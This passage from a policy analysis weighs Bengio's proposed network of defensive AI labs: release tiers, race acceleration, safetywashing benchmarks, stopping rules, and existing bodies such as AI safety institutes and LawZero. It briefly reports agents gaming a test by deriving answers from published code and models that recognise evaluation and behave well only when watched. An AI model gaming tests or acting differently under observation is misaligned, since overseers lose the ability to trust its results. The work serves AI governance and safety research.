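Suppose one of the labs develops a test of whether a model can break into hospital networks. The panel should publish what the test measures, how the scoring works and how each model did, so that regulators and other researchers can criticize the test. The questions and answers should stay within the labs' network, because developers could train their models on them. In OpenAI's incident, most of the agents had worked out correct answers from the test's published code. The lab could publish old questions when it replaces them, so that outsiders could check its past results.

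A tool that finds software flaws belongs in the network-only tier. All the labs can use it to check the software of hospitals and power companies, but criminals could use it to find targets. A lab that finds a flaw should report it to the manufacturer immediately, as OpenAI did with the flaws its agents had exploited in the shared software. The lab could publish the details once a repair is available, or after 90 days, a common deadline among security researchers.

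Keeping the tool secret also denies it to defenders who can't send their data to a lab. Hugging Face used open models on its own systems to investigate the July break-in. At each six-month review, the panel should run the tool and the best openly available model on the same 50 programs. If the open model finds nearly as many flaws, criminals already have a comparable tool, and the panel should release this one.

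A training method that halves the compute needed for a given level of ability should at first be kept at one site. Anyone who learned it, including the people Bengio wants to defend against, could train a stronger model with the chips they already have. Ho and colleagues would publish safety findings but let member states own or license innovations with commercial value. Licensing this method would spread it almost as surely as publishing it, so the network should share only safe applications, such as a medical model trained with it.

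After three months, the panel would decide whether the other labs may use the method. The labs need it to stay equally strong, but it might contain a fault that would then affect them all. More reviewers would make it more likely that somebody finds the fault, but also that somebody leaks the method. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal such a method. If each person who knows it has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the risk of a leak that year is about 5% with five people, 20% with 22 and 63% with 100.

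With these numbers, using 22 reviewers would give a 90% chance of finding a fault, but also a 20% risk of a leak each year. That risk is probably worth taking for a method the labs intend to use in their defensive AI. Otherwise, the five people who know the method should write it down, lock it away and work on something else.

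## Avoiding a faster race in AI capabilities

Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from the labs, but the labs could still speed up AI development by competing in it. Bengio wants defensive AI to be more intelligent than rogue AI, and he expects whoever builds a rogue AI to draw on the latest published research. The labs would therefore have to be ahead of everything published, so a network of three would add three competitors at or beyond the frontier. If this reasoning is right, the network would give companies and rival states a reason to hurry, which would make the next rogue AI more capable and require the labs to improve their defensive AI again.

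Bengio warned in December 2023 that "we must not precipitate an AI race". His rules against dominance, investors and publication remove some motives for racing, but none of them limits how capable the labs' own models may become.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why speed is dangerous in itself. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before newer models replace it. They will know less when AI reaches a dangerous level of capability.

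The network would also pay for safety research, which counts in its favour. Let *s* be the share by which it increases the world's safety research, and *a* the share by which it shortens the time left before dangerous AI arrives. More safety research gets done in total if:

- (1 + *s*) × (1 − *a*) > 1

If the network adds 20% to safety research, *a*, the fraction of the remaining time lost to faster AI progress, has to stay below 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%. With five years left, that is a loss of ten months. The acceptable loss is smaller in practice, because governments also need the time to pass laws and negotiate treaties.

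### How much faster could it make things?

The network could speed up AI development in four ways. Its safety research could make AI more capable, its secrets could leak, it could add to the demand for chips and researchers, and rival states could respond with their own projects.

*Capability spillover* occurs when research done for safety also makes AI more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Safety researchers worked on RLHF as a way to make AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots much better products. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on the method between 2017 and 2020, arguing that other techniques worked nearly as well and that somebody else would have developed RLHF as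 it became more valuable. He also expects spillover from safety research to be a small part of total progress, since few people do this research and they aren't trying to speed up AI development.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that progress compounds, so a small early gain can have large effects later. It also argues that small accelerations soon add up if every safety researcher excuses their own.

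The point about compounding is weaker than it sounds. Suppose AI capabilities double every year, and a discovery gives every developer an immediate gain of 2%. Developers then reach any later level of capability about 10 days sooner (log₂(1.02) ≈ 0.029 years), whether it was two or ten years away. A commenter on the article also objects that, with steady exponential growth, an early gain saves only the time everyone else would have needed to make it. The effect is larger if the discovery makes progress permanently faster, for example by attracting investors. If progress were 2% faster, developers would reach a level that was five years away about 36 days sooner.

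One participant in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guesses that ChatGPT may have increased AI investment by 2% to 5%, and that this could bring AGI one to two weeks closer.

Another kind of spillover could be much larger. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that unsolved alignment problems may hold back capabilities, because people can't make good use of uncontrollable systems in research or products. If the network solved those problems, capabilities could advance faster. That would be acceptable if its method really made AI controllable. The worst outcome would be a method that only seems to work, because companies would release more powerful systems with no gain in safety.

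A leaked advance could matter more than ordinary spillover. For example, one of the labs might find a way to halve the compute needed for a given level of ability. Estimates from 2022 and 2023 suggested that the cost of reaching a fixed level falls tenfold every two years. At that rate, the cost halves in 2 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 0.6 years, so a leak could put every other developer about seven months ahead of where they would otherwise be. With a 20% chance of a leak each year, the expected acceleration is about six weeks for every year the lab tries to keep the method secret. The true figure is probably lower, because the companies might soon have found the method themselves.

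The demand for chips and researchers looks less worrying. A network with $10 billion a year would spend 1.4% as much as the $725 billion that four large companies planned to invest in 2026. If only a quarter of their investment goes to developing new models, the figure is 5.5%. By the guess above, that might bring AGI about two weeks closer. A network with $100 million would have a hundredth of that effect.

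The network's demand for chips might not speed up the race at first. Chip factories take years to build, so in the short run the network would mostly be buying chips that companies would otherwise have used. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for the network would also slow OpenAI down a little, but a graduate who learns frontier methods at the network may later take them to a company.

The response of rival states is the hardest effect to estimate and could be the largest. Suppose an agreement between the United States and China would delay the most dangerous systems by a year, and the network makes that agreement 10 percentage points less likely. The expected loss is then about five weeks of delay, before counting any new project that either government starts in response. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a small change in the chance of an agreement can outweigh all the network's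 benefits.

What the labs do matters more than how much they spend, because secret frontier labs could alarm the Chinese government even if their budget were tiny compared with Google's.

### Can a funder tell safety from capability?

Ideally, a funder would check each year whether the labs had made AI safer or just more capable. Safety benchmarks, the obvious way to check, may not show the difference. These are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many of them mostly measured general capability.

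The researchers gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on 12 tests in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. This score explained about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

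| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power in text-based games | −46.1% |
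| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four benchmarks measured capability about as well as the capability tests did. A company could train a larger model, report a better ETHICS score and call it progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They also found that intuition was a poor guide to which benchmarks correlated with capability, and recommended that designers of new benchmarks publish that correlation.

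These figures show that more capable models do better on ETHICS, but not that teaching a model ethics makes it better at mathematics, which would be spillover. If the correlation is high, a funder can't use the benchmark to distinguish progress in safety from progress in capabilities. To measure spillover, the lab has to compare the same model with and without the new safety method.

Later studies have made a single safety score look even less useful. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. Scores on one version of a widely used bias test correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. This may partly reflect different but reasonable definitions of bias, so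 a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is bad.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines tests for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. In one test, R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Because about 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" would score 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested.

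The link with capability also depended on which score was used. The ability to tell safe from unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge, but the ability to recognize safe records had a correlation of only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 with just nine models, so a funder who tests only a handful could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on the failures of AI agents, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour made agents considerably less vulnerable than gains in general capability alone would predict. The labs can therefore make progress on safety that isn't just a by-product of more powerful models, but they will need several tests to show that they have done so.

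### Too weak to defend or strong enough to race

A network that is small compared with the AI companies would do little to speed up the race, but its models would be years behind and might not protect anyone. A network big enough to match a rogue AI could provoke the race that Bengio warned against. How serious this dilemma is depends on how far a defender's models can lag behind the frontier and still protect people.

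Common estimates put the best open models, which anyone can download, 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability measured. Bengio's estimate for the leading Chinese models in April 2026 was about six months. Criminals who remove the safeguards from a downloaded model have roughly that handicap. Let *L* be the attackers' lag behind the frontier, *D* the defenders' lag, and *m* the time that defenders need to find flaws, repair them and get the repairs installed. The defenders are ready in time if:

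- *D* + *m* ≤ *L*

If preparation takes three months, the defenders can afford the following lags:

| Source of the rogue AI | Attackers' lag | Longest lag for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Open model, longest estimate | 12 months | 9 months |
| Open model, at Bengio's estimate | 6 months | 3 months |
| Open model, shortest estimate | 3 months | None |
| Newest model of a leading company | None | Defenders need the model 3 months early |

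A network that trained its own models on a budget of $1 billion a year would be too late in every case. With immediate access to the companies' best models, even a much smaller network could be ready for attacks with open models. The smaller network would fail only in the last case, when a leading company loses control of its newest model or refuses to share it. Founders would pay for frontier labs mainly to cover that case, and those labs would still have to be three months ahead of the company.

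The calculation treats every month as equal, but a model may suddenly improve at the one skill an attacker needs. It also assumes that defenders know what to prepare for. Still, it gives the network a strong reason never to publish the weights of a capable model, because publishing them would shorten the attackers' lag.

### Four ways to defend without racing

Specialized defensive tools are the least likely to speed up the race. A program that detects intruders in a hospital network doesn't help anyone build a better chatbot. But the most useful tools, such as AI that finds software flaws, are usually built on general models and improve when those models do. Building specialized tools is therefore a good use of existing models but a weak reason to train bigger ones.

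Another option is *AI that can't act on its own*, which answers questions or predicts the results of an action. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, is working on this kind of AI. Such systems have few commercial uses, so companies would have less reason to copy them. The labs could use them to check plans and one another's defenders, but the systems would be less useful against an attack that takes minutes, because nobody would have time to read the answer and respond. A thief could also connect a stolen model to software that carries out its suggestions, so its weights would need as much protection as those of any other model with the same knowledge.

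*Using companies' models* avoids most of the costs of frontier training, and the labs could still do most kinds of safety research. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* examines 477 papers and blog posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025. An AI model classified each by how much its main result depended on access to the most capable systems of the time:

- 64.4% needed no AI model at all, or only models behind the frontier.
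- 32.9% benefited from more capable models but could have shown the main result without frontier ones.
- 2.7% needed a frontier model.

The last share was 7.3% among the most cited work and 8.9% in research on monitoring and controlling AI, which is closest to what Bengio's labs would do. These numbers cover only published research, and people without access to frontier models can't publish much about them. The numbers also don't show whether a weaker model can stop a stronger one. But they undermine the claim that a safety lab must train frontier models to be useful. The labs could rent access to those models for the few projects that need it, though a company could end that access at any time.

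The network could also tie its growth to an agreed slowdown. The labs would work on countermeasures with existing models and train frontier models only if the leading developers had accepted a limit that outsiders could check. The labs could then get chips and researchers without a bidding war, and would have less reason to rush. But the slowdown may never come, in which case the network would stay small as the danger grew.

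Demis Hassabis described something similar in a January 2026 interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang at Davos, quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI*. He imagined an international version of CERN for the last steps before AGI, where philosophers, social scientists and economists would work with technologists and help decide what people want from the technology. He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

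Renting companies' models is the best of these options for a new network, whose main product should be specialized tools. The network should also spend some of its research money on AI that can't act on its own. Its founders should commit to training frontier models only if AI development slows down, even though this might leave the network without strong defensive AI of its own.

### What the calls and pauses of 2026 change

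Cooperation between the companies looked a little more likely in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. NDTV reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that month, warning that AI could kill everyone.

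The companies had also begun to pause some of their own work. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training its latest models after more trouble with its agents, according to the Associated Press.

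These pauses show that a leading company can stop for safety reasons and survive. They are much weaker evidence that an agreed slowdown could work, because each company chose when to stop and could choose when to start again. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. The US government opposes rules that would force it to.

Safety pauses by leading developers strengthen the case against the network training frontier models. A company is more willing to pause if it has a comfortable lead. If publicly funded labs used the pause to catch up, they would shrink that lead and punish the company for its caution. The network's founders could promise not to start a frontier training run while a leading developer has paused for safety reasons, and to stop any run already under way if the other developers also stop.

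The calls for outside evaluators also give the network a job that doesn't require a frontier model. It could send staff to the companies to evaluate new models before release, and these evaluators should not depend on the companies for their salaries. Their work would give defenders the early access they need to prepare for a rogue AI from a leading company. In return, the staff would have to keep the companies' methods secret, even from the network's own model builders, so that they don't become another source of leaks.

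### Stopping rules for the charter

A funder can't rely on the labs to notice that they have joined the race, because the labs' researchers will believe in their own projects. The charter should therefore specify in advance which results would make the labs stop and who measures those results.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes that a fund pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capabilities, in the sense used by Ren and colleagues, is below a fixed limit. In its model, the limit can be higher if dangerous AI is further off or if a project yields more safety for the same spillover. It must be lower if much safety work remains.

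A fixed limit is a good idea, but the correlation is the wrong thing to measure because it describes a benchmark, not a project. The studies by Desai, Wang and their colleagues also show how much it depends on the test and the models. Comparing one model with and without the new method is more direct, but it needs a large test. If a model solves 40% of general tasks, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 4 percentage points between the two versions when each is tested on 1,000 tasks. With 4,800 tasks each, that margin shrinks to about 2 points. Testing both versions on the same tasks would reduce the number needed.

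These rules would cover the main ways in which the network could speed up the race. The exact limits are suggestions:

| What triggers the rule | How to measure it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A safety method raises general capability by more than 2 points | Outside evaluators test the same model with and without it | The method stays secret, and the lab stops developing it until a review |
| A model in training overtakes the best one that customers can already use | Evaluators give both the same private tests several times during training | Training stops |
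| A capability advance leaks | Auditors check access records and search new papers and products for the network's methods | All work on capabilities stops until they find the cause |
| The network buys more than 1% of the AI chips sold in a year | The funder compares its orders with manufacturers' sales | The network buys no more that year |
| A stronger model doesn't improve the defences | The labs repeat the same attack exercises with the old and new models | The labs go back to the weaker model |
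| A slowdown that allowed frontier training ends | Inspectors count chips and check data centres | The funder stops paying for frontier training |

The rule against overtaking customers' models conflicts with Bengio's wish for defenders that surpass any rogue AI. The network's founders could allow an exception during a verified slowdown, when a more capable public model is less likely to set off a race. Without such a slowdown, the rule should hold, and the network should accept that it can't match a leading company's unreleased models.

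If a rival government announces a new AI project or walks out of safety talks, an independent review should follow within 90 days. The labs should not shut automatically, since that would give a hostile government an effective veto over them. The reviewers would look at whether the government had planned the project anyway and whether inspections or a narrower mission for the labs might reassure it.

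Some effects won't show up in these measurements until it is too late. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of whether the method would help people misuse AI. The network could require one with every project proposal, along with a guess at how a company would use the result. The labs should also record how much time AI tools save them on safety and on capability work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety work may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. If the tools double the pace of capability work but barely help with safety, the labs should move people from capability work to safety.

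A stopping rule is easier to obey if nobody loses their job over it. The funder could keep a year's salaries in reserve and guarantee researchers other work within the network. It should also pay the evaluators separately and give them the power to stop a training run, with the lab free to appeal afterwards.

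## Whether existing institutions already do the job

By late 2026, governments had funded many parts of Bengio's proposed network, but nobody had combined them. Nine countries and the European Union have public bodies that test AI models. Britain runs an international fund for alignment research. The EU is planning large computing centres, and Canada and Germany are funding LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit. Founders who know which parts are missing can avoid duplicating what governments already fund.

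### Eight tests

The eight tests below follow the September 2023 essay and the summary of it on Bengio's blog. Three of them need a definition:

- "Several labs" means at least three separate organizations that do technical research, because Bengio's argument doesn't work with fewer.
- "Large compute" means enough to train a frontier model. By the Centre for Future Generations' estimate, that took about 40,000 superchips at one site in 2024.
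- "Confidential countermeasures" means that the institution develops defences against harmful AI and deliberately keeps some of them from outsiders.

"Partly" means that an institution has a weak version of the feature, or has it for only some of its work.

| Test | Network of AI safety institutes | UK institute and its fund | EU projects | LawZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several labs | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
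| Several countries | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Nonprofit and independent | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mostly public money | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Multilateral oversight | No | No | Partly | No |
| Large compute of its own | No | No | Planned | No |
| Confidential countermeasures | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Results shared among members | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

No institution passes more than three of the tests, and none passes any of the last four. Governments in many countries have set up public bodies, but they haven't put them under joint control, given them enough computing power to train a frontier model, or had them develop secret defences together.

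### The network of AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain created the first in November 2023 from a "Foundation Model Taskforce" it had set up that April. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that all three were technical bodies inside government, concentrated on the safety of advanced AI, and had no power to regulate.

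The AI safety institutes formed a network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) promised to help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest solutions. At the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes presented a first joint test, using Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Members tested AI agents together in later rounds.

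In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Two members had already dropped "safety" from their own names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. A name doesn't determine what researchers do, but the network's purpose has also narrowed. Its members now concentrate on measuring what AI systems can do, which takes them further from Bengio's idea of building defences.

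They finished their first joint guidance in July 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how outside organizations that test AI models should choose what to measure, make two tests comparable, get a model to show its full ability, and decide what records to keep. Shared guidance matters because if a British and a Japanese team give the same model different amounts of time or different software tools, their scores can differ even though the model hasn't changed.

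The network's rating for sharing is only "partly" because most of what it publishes concerns testing methods. Canada's institute argued in a separate article that evaluators should disclose a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about chemical weapons or working methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. This resembles the rule for safety tests in the release tiers described earlier. But the institute's approach keeps dangerous material from the public, whereas Bengio wanted the labs to exchange such material with one another.

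The existing network of government AI safety institutes has no joint board that could give its members orders. Each institute answers to its own government, so a change of government in one country can change its institute's mission. The other institutes would continue their work, which gives the network some of the robustness Bengio wanted. But that work is testing, which doesn't stop a rogue AI that someone has already released.

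Testing is also getting harder. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cites the report's warning that models increasingly recognize when somebody is studying them. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass all of them. This strengthens Bengio's case for a Plan B, since governments that rely on testing alone have no other safeguard when a test misses something.

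The institutes are cheap by the standards of AI development. Araujo and colleagues list these sums for 2024:

| Jurisdiction | Money | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £100 million until 2030 | Tests, research, international coordination |
| Canada | CAN$50 million | Tests |
| European Union | €46.5 million to set up its AI Office | Regulation and tests |
| Singapore | $37 million to set up an earlier centre | Research |
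| United States | $10 million for 2024/2025 | Tests and standards |

Together, these amounts total roughly $260 million over several years, less than 1% of the cost of the European frontier lab discussed earlier. Araujo and colleagues found no clear figures for Japan and France. The amounts have since changed. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that Canada's institute received $50 million in the recent national AI strategy, though this may not be new money, since it is the same sum as in 2024.

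### Britain's institute and its alignment fund

AISI does more than most members of the network. In 2024 it had dozens of researchers, including some of the best-known people in AI safety, while the American institute had about a dozen staff. It has published a report on trends in frontier AI and a playbook for engineers who build tests. It also runs tests with the companies' safeguards turned off, like the ones that went wrong in July 2026.

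The UK AI Security Institute does not meet the test of independence, because it is part of the British government's science and technology ministry. It also has too little compute. Britain's largest public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 chips and serves many other researchers. The frontier standard in 2024 was 80,000 chips, counting each superchip as two.

The Alignment Project, AISI's international fund, is more relevant to the network's founders than AISI itself. It started in July 2025 with £15 million and gives grants to outside researchers, including some abroad. Its partners include Canada's institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. A British body has therefore already worked out how to fund safety research across borders with another government's institute. The network could copy the fund's application forms, expert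 review process and perhaps even its grant agreements.

But grants don't create labs. A university team with £1 million can study one question for a few years, but then its members look for other work and nobody is responsible for keeping the hospital software safe. Having companies among the funders would also be awkward for Bengio's labs, which might have to defend people against one of those companies' models. The initial fund was about $20 million, roughly the same as LawZero's first-year budget.

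### The EU's "CERN for AI"

In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said at a summit in Paris that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". The Commission has since used similar words for two initiatives. One is a series of AI gigafactories, large computing centres for which it announced a €20 billion fund. The other, AI for Science, consists mostly of calls for research proposals under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme.

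Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, two leaders of Cairne, the confederation of AI laboratories, accused the Commission in Science|Business of "playing with words". They list six features that they think made CERN successful:

1. A treaty between governments gives it legitimacy and financial stability.
2. No company, single country or body such as the Commission controls it directly, and it takes only public money.
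3. Each member sends one scientific and one political delegate to its governing body.
4. Its funding is large and lasts for decades.
5. It brings people and equipment together in one place.
6. Researchers come from all over Europe and later take what they have learned home.

Their criticism of the name is fair. The Commission runs the gigafactory programme and companies are supposed to help pay for the centres, so the programme lacks the second feature. It also lacks the fifth, because the centres will be in several countries. The funding is large, but EU budgets run for seven years, not decades. Hoos and Irgens aren't neutral, since the laboratories they represent would benefit from a real CERN for AI, but their description of CERN matches its convention.

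A CERN for AI with all six features on Cairne's list would still fail some of Bengio's tests. Having only one site creates a single point of failure, and researchers who return to companies after a few years spread knowledge, which a lab with secret defences has to avoid. The first four features suit Bengio's network well, but the last two would have to change.

The EU projects are rated "partly" for multilateral oversight because the member states and the European Parliament supervise the Commission. No other institution in the comparison rates as high. The gigafactories are also the only plan here that could meet the frontier standard for compute. If each has 100,000 chips, training a frontier model by the 2024 standard would take four fifths of one gigafactory. The companies that helped pay for it would be unlikely to give up that much. A countermeasures lab could manage with 1%, or 1,000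 chips, and founders in EU countries could ask for that share while the rules for using the gigafactories are still negotiable.

### LawZero

LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a system with no goals of its own that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. LawZero intends it to act as a guardrail, checking what AI agents are about to do, and to help with scientific research.

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with about 15 staff and about $30 million from donors such as Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. He told Axios, in *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety*, that the money would cover the basic research for about 18 months, and he named governments as possible backers. The total passed $35 million after a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs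 Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*.

In September 2026, Canada and Germany jointly committed "up to" CAN$300 million (about US$216 million) to LawZero. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, a Polish news report, puts Canada's share at CAN$150 million and Germany's at €100 million, which is slightly more. If both governments pay the full amount and donors have given US$35 million, about 86% of LawZero's money is public. The share may be a little lower, because LawZero also lists the chip maker Nvidia among its backers and doesn't say how much each has given.

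LawZero's funding from Canada and Germany passes the test of public funding but makes the test of independence somewhat harder to pass. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* quotes LawZero as saying it chose to be a nonprofit "to ensure it is insulated from market and government pressures". The two governments now pay for most of its work, and if either withdrew, LawZero would lose more than two fifths of its funding. A joint grant is still safer than one from a single government, since neither government can threaten to withdraw all the money.

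The two governments also want commercial and national benefits from the grant. It grew out of a partnership between them, whose first agreement stressed "commercial champions" and the adoption of AI (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies*, 2025). In LawZero's announcement of the grant, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, hopes for AI built "on Canadian terms", and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, hopes for greater technological sovereignty. These aims do not conflict with safety at the moment, but they could later, for example if LawZero wanted to keep a powerful system secret and the ministers wanted Canadian and German companies to use it.

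LawZero plans to open an office in Berlin and to build its own computing centre in Canada with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C (LawZero, 2026). The Berlin office isn't a partner lab, because it will presumably have the same management and methods as Montreal and so make the same mistakes. LawZero hasn't announced any independent labs abroad with which it shares secret results, so it fails the tests for several labs and shared results.

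It is also small next to a frontier developer. Suppose it spent the entire government grant on computers over three years, with nothing left for staff. At about $52,000 a year for each superchip and everything it needs to run:

- $216 million / 3 = $72 million a year
- $72 million / $52,000 ≈ 1,400 superchips

That is about 3.5% of the 2024 frontier standard. Bengio seems to have planned for this. When he launched LawZero, he said the aim was to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models (quoted in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). He added that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

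For oversight, LawZero has an independent board and a Global Advisory Council. Their members include two former prime ministers, Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand and Stefan Löfven of Sweden, and the writer Yuval Noah Harari. The members don't represent their countries, and no group of states can replace them. LawZero partly meets the test for countermeasures because its guardrail is one, but the guardrail protects people only if whoever runs the agent installs it. Criminals who download a model will leave it out, so LawZero's main project doesn't replace the defenders Bengio wanted in 2023 for cases in which rules fail.

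### What Bengio has said since

Bengio has said little about a network of defensive labs since 2023, although several of its ideas recur. His December 2025 essay, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, sorts the dangers of very advanced AI into three kinds: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. He concludes that the world should manage such AI as a global public good. He again uses "rogue AI" to mean something separate from people with bad intentions, as he did in his July 2023 testimony.

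In slides for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, Bengio presented LawZero as his own project and added that "many other endeavours are needed". He also called for treaties and for technology to check that countries keep them. A month before the December essay, he had co-signed the blueprint for frontier models built by middle powers, so he still supported joint development.

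In his 2026 statements, Bengio put regulation first. He told the UN Security Council on 23 September that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He also called for licences, liability insurance and a shared mechanism for reporting incidents. The closest he came to his 2023 plan was a call for countries to work together on technical solutions that make AI safe by design, but he didn't mention a network of labs. He didn't mention one that month to AFP either, when he said AI had to be governed through "institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards" (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). In October he joined 400 scientists in a letter calling for an international AI regulator and for AI security breaches to be made public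 (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

A short speech to diplomats leaves out a great deal, so his silence about the labs doesn't prove that he has changed his mind. The verdicts in this table describe his public statements:

| Feature of the 2023 plan | Verdict | What he says or does now |
|---|---|---|
| Several labs in several countries | Dropped as a demand | Asks for joint technical work without naming a network |
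| Democracies only | Changed | Appeals to every country, including China |
| Nonprofit and independent | Kept | Founded LawZero in that form |
| Mostly public money | Changed | Would also take money from donors and AI companies |
| Multilateral oversight | Kept and widened | Wants treaties and an international regulator |
| Defenders as capable as rogue AI | Kept in a new form | Wants guardrails at least as smart as the agents they check |
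| Confidential countermeasures | Dropped as a demand | Stresses open research and public reports of breaches |
| Results shared among members | Changed | Supports sharing safety research among all countries |

Bengio's position on membership has changed less than it appears. In 2023 he already wanted common safety standards with China and reserved only the secret work for allies. He now rarely mentions secret work, which leaves only the open part of the proposal. In July 2026 he was on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research, alongside scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes contributed, as did Sam Ramadori of LawZero. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue that rival countries can share much of this research, except for sensitive intellectual property, with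 little or no loss of competitive advantage.

The new form of defence matters more. A guardrail prevents an agent from going rogue, so it belongs with regulation, as a tool that careful developers use or that the law makes others use. The defenders Bengio proposed in 2023 were meant to respond if prevention failed, and he hasn't explained who would do that now. A founder who wants to justify a countermeasures lab therefore has to rely on his 2023 argument rather than his recent speeches.

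### Why governments chose testing bodies

The documents give some reasons for setting up testing institutes, but none for rejecting defensive labs. Araujo and colleagues explicitly leave open why the institutes emerged, but they report that Britain wanted to concentrate government work on the most advanced models, and that governments had a lot to learn before they could keep up with AI companies. Britain and the United States presented their plans at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Eight large technology firms agreed there to let Britain and its partners test their models, so the institutes had something to test almost immediately.

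Bengio himself supported government AI safety institutes. *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2023) quotes him the day after the summit as saying that governments "won't be able to regulate something … that they don't master". He objected only to the burden of proof, because he wanted companies to show that their products were safe before getting a licence instead of leaving the authorities to search for dangers.

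A later British press release, on the network's new name, emphasizes commerce. It says that public trust in AI is vital to its adoption, which brings jobs and growth. CityNews reports that warnings about extinction faded from the headlines after the Trump administration took office, as several countries, including Canada, turned to the economic benefits of AI. A test that reassures customers fits this economic priority better than a secret lab preparing for a disaster.

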